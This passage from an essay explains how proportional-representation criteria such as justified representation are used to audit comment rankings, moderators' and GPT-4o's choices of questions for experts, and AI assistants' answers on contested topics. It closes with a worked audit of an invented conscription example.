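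Revel and colleagues imposed JR with a method called GreedyCC. As long as some comment has a full quota of supporters among the people who approve nothing on the slate so far, the method adds the comment that most of those people approve. It then fills the remaining places by score. The first stage never used more than two of the eight places, which explains why imposing JR reduced the score so little.

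Even these losses are larger than JR requires, because GreedyCC runs its first stage whether or not the top-scoring slate already satisfies JR. The classifier's score fell by about 11%, although its top-scoring slate already satisfied JR on every question. If a platform checked first and changed only the slates that failed, the same figures imply an average loss of about 3% for engagement and for diverse approval, and none for the classifier.

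In theory, requiring JR can lower the score much more. Suppose six people on the left all approve comment 1, six on the right all approve comment 2, and one person from each side also approves comments 3, 4 and 5. With three places, diverse approval picks 3, 4 and 5, since no other comment has any support on both sides. Ten of the 12 people then approve nothing on the slate. A slate that satisfies JR must include comments 1 and 2, which score zero, so it can score only a third as much. In general, the highest score under diverse approval can be up to *k* times the highest score of a slate that satisfies JR. For a classifier that ignores approvals, this ratio has no limit.

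Real opinions often fall into a few groups, which keeps the price low. If everyone belongs to one of γ groups, each of which agrees on some comment, and γ is less than *k*, the price is at most *k*/(*k* − γ), however comments are scored. With eight places and two groups, this limit is 1.33. In the running example, swapping one of the five A-statements for a B-statement has a price of about 1.15.

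JR is still a weak requirement. On one Remesh question, the diverse-approval slate satisfied JR even though 23% of participants approved nothing on the slate. These participants made up nearly two quotas, but no comment had a full quota of supporters among them.

The classifier's perfect record also covers only ten questions about protests, too few to establish that selecting for civility generally produces fair slates. Revel and colleagues suggest that respectful, well-reasoned comments may appeal to many different groups. But Remesh predicted most of the approvals, and its predictions may favour longer comments, which the classifier also tends to score higher. Earlier research found that civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African American English and comments about experiences of racism.

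### Auditing the questions put to experts

In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public discusses a policy in small groups and then puts questions to experts. The groups propose far more questions than the experts can answer, so a moderator chooses which to ask. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) audited these choices for 12 panels, eight on reforming American democracy and four on AI chatbots and agents. Each panel had 48 to 293 proposed questions and room for 7 to 11.

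The participants had not voted on one another's questions, so the researchers treated each proposed question as one participant. They measured how much that participant would value another question by the similarity of the two texts. The measure was the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Write *u*ᵢ(*q*) for the value of question *q* to participant *i*, and *v*ᵢ for the value of the slate, which is the value of the closest question on it. The audit has three steps:

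1. Calculate *v*ᵢ for every participant.
2. For each proposed question *q*, try each of these values as a threshold τ and count the participants with *u*ᵢ(*q*) > τ and *v*ᵢ ≤ τ. They all value *q* more than any of them values the slate.
3. Divide the largest count by the quota, *n*/*k*. The result is the slate's JR value.

A JR value of 1 or more means a full quota of participants has a justified complaint. A value of 0.5 means the largest group with a complaint is half a quota. The method takes time proportional to *mn*² for *m* questions and *n* participants. A faster version sorts the participants first and takes time proportional to *mn* log *n*.

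De and colleagues compared the moderators' slates with random ones, with slates that an optimisation program built from the proposed questions, and with new questions written by GPT-4o. They generated 100 GPT-4o slates per panel from a single prompt containing all the proposed questions.

| Method | Range of JR values | Panels with a value of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 of 12 |
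| Random selection, average | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 of 12 |
| Optimisation | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, average | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0 of 12 |

Six of the twelve moderators' slates failed, three of them very narrowly. In one of those three, seven participants had a complaint, just over the quota of 6.75. The worst failure was on a panel about chatbots, where the largest group with a complaint was more than twice the quota. Random selection did better there on average.

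GPT-4o's average slate was more representative than the moderator's on 10 of the 12 panels. Its best slate was at least as representative as the optimised one on six, which is possible because a model can combine several proposals into a new question. But identifying the best of the 100 slates required the audit. An organiser who used the first slate without checking it would have had much less assurance that it was representative.

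The comparison favours optimisation, which directly minimises the JR value that the audit measures. As a partial check, De and colleagues optimised slates with one embedding model and audited them with two others. All the slates still passed, and the highest value was 0.86. A more serious limitation is that nobody asked participants whether they felt represented. A moderator may also have chosen questions for good reasons that text similarity can't capture, such as knowing which ones the experts could answer.

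### When a simple method is enough

A slate always satisfies JR if fewer than one quota of participants approve nothing on it. For a slate with eight places, more than 87.5% of participants must approve something on it to meet this condition. The classifier's slates met it on all ten questions. Designers can therefore start by counting the participants who approve nothing on the slate, and need to look for agreement among them only if they make up at least one quota.

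The other rankings failed when the same people approved most of the selected comments. This happens with engagement ranking when one large group agrees on many comments, and with diverse approval ranking when a few people with ties to both sides supply all the cross-party support. Dividing people by party in advance doesn't prevent it, because a comment can have some support in every party while most members of each reject it.

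For comment rankings, the evidence therefore favours keeping the ordinary method, checking its slates, and repairing any that fail the check. Designers who want EJR or EJR+ must also check whether large groups have enough places on the slate.

### What does not carry over to assistants

An assistant's answer usually has fewer places than the eight that moderators fill, so JR protects only larger groups. An answer with a single viewpoint would fail only if everyone rejected that viewpoint and agreed on the same alternative. A high pass rate would therefore not mean that assistants choose better than moderators. Auditors should decide how many viewpoints each answer could hold at its length and count any unused places as empty, so that an assistant can't pass by saying very little.

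Text similarity is also a poor substitute for approval when the texts express opinions. "Conscription would strengthen the country" and "Conscription would weaken the country" differ by one word, but few people would approve both. Text similarity works better for questions to experts, because supporters and opponents of conscription may both want to know what it costs.

The small loss from requiring JR may not carry over to assistants either. Revel and colleagues measured what a ranking loses when it passes over a high-scoring comment. An assistant can add a sentence or merge two viewpoints instead, which would make the answer longer or less clear, and nobody has measured that effect.

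### How to audit an assistant

No published audit appears to test a deployed assistant's answers against JR, EJR or core stability. The closest tests are Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark and PluralEval. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) and Wu and Bodhwani both discuss these as measures of coverage. Paired-prompt tests compare the help that two sides get. Kraiczy and colleagues test a proportional condition, but they apply it to the selection of simulated people. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, real people rate whole answers, so their ratings can't identify an omitted viewpoint that a group would have preferred.

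An audit would not require access to the model. *Check, Please* (2026) studies the same situation in clustering, where an auditor receives a finished selection and has to certify it whatever method produced it. For an assistant, the audit could run as follows:

1. Choose a reference population and a set of contested questions, and recruit a random sample of people. Before they see any answers, ask them to write their own view on each question.
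2. Put each question to the assistant several times in new accounts, since its answers vary. Have at least two people divide each answer into separate viewpoints.
3. List the viewpoints that the answer omitted, using what the participants wrote and what other assistants answered.
4. Ask participants which viewpoints they approve, in random order and without revealing which ones the assistant included.
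5. For each omitted viewpoint, look for a group with a justified complaint.

In step 4, an audit should ask about each viewpoint separately, not about the answer as a whole. Fu and colleagues similarly switched to asking, in their version of the coverage benchmark, whether a response contains at least one clear perspective that matches a user's view, rather than whether the whole response represents that view.

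Every participant should judge all the viewpoints in the answer, because the test counts people who approve an omitted viewpoint but none in the answer. They can each judge a random selection of the omitted viewpoints. For example, if an answer has four viewpoints and omits 30, each participant could judge the four and 15 of the others. With 2,000 participants, about 1,000 would judge each omitted viewpoint. A share near 25% would then have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, or just over four if the auditor allows for testing 30 viewpoints at once. Estimating results for minorities reliably takes a large sample, which is why *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* increased its sample from 300 to 1,000 responses.

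### An invented audit

In an invented example, an assistant answers a question about conscription with four viewpoints. Two are in favour, one because conscription helps defence and the other because it brings together people from different backgrounds. Two are against, one because it restricts freedom and the other because it wastes money on training people who soon leave. The answer omits two others: that everyone should do civilian service in hospitals or care homes, and that the country should have a smaller army of professional volunteers. The sample has 1,000 people, so the quota is 250.

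| Participants | Approve in the answer | Approve among the omitted |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | defence, bringing people together | neither |
| 400 | freedom | professional army |
| 120 | wasted money | professional army |
| 300 | nothing | civilian service |

The answer looks balanced, with two viewpoints on each side, and 70% of participants approve at least one of them. For each omitted viewpoint, the auditor counts supporters according to how many of the answer's viewpoints they approve.

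| Omitted viewpoint | Supporters who approve nothing in the answer (limit 250) | Supporters who approve at most one viewpoint in it (limit 500) | Δ (limit 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian service | 300 | 300 | 0.30 |
| Professional army | 0 | 520 | 0.26 |

The answer fails JR because 300 people support civilian service and approve nothing in the answer. Their JR value is 300/250, or 1.2. The answer also fails EJR+ because 520 people support a professional army, enough for two quotas, but each approves only one viewpoint in the answer.

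The first result is more certain than the second. Given the margin of error, supporters of civilian service make up roughly 27% to 33% of the population, which is above the 25% they need. Supporters of a professional army make up roughly 49% to 55%, so they may fall short of the 50% they need.

The assistant could fix both problems without lengthening its answer. If it replaced the point about bringing people together with civilian service, and the point about wasted money with the professional army, everyone would approve at least one viewpoint. The answer would then satisfy both EJR+ and core stability.

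The revised answer has one argument for military conscription and two viewpoints against it, so it would score lower on a test of whether both sides get equal space. To check whether the change made the answer worse, the auditor could show both versions to new participants and ask which is clearer and more useful. If they rated the two about the same, the assistant could represent another 300 participants with almost no loss of clarity or usefulness.
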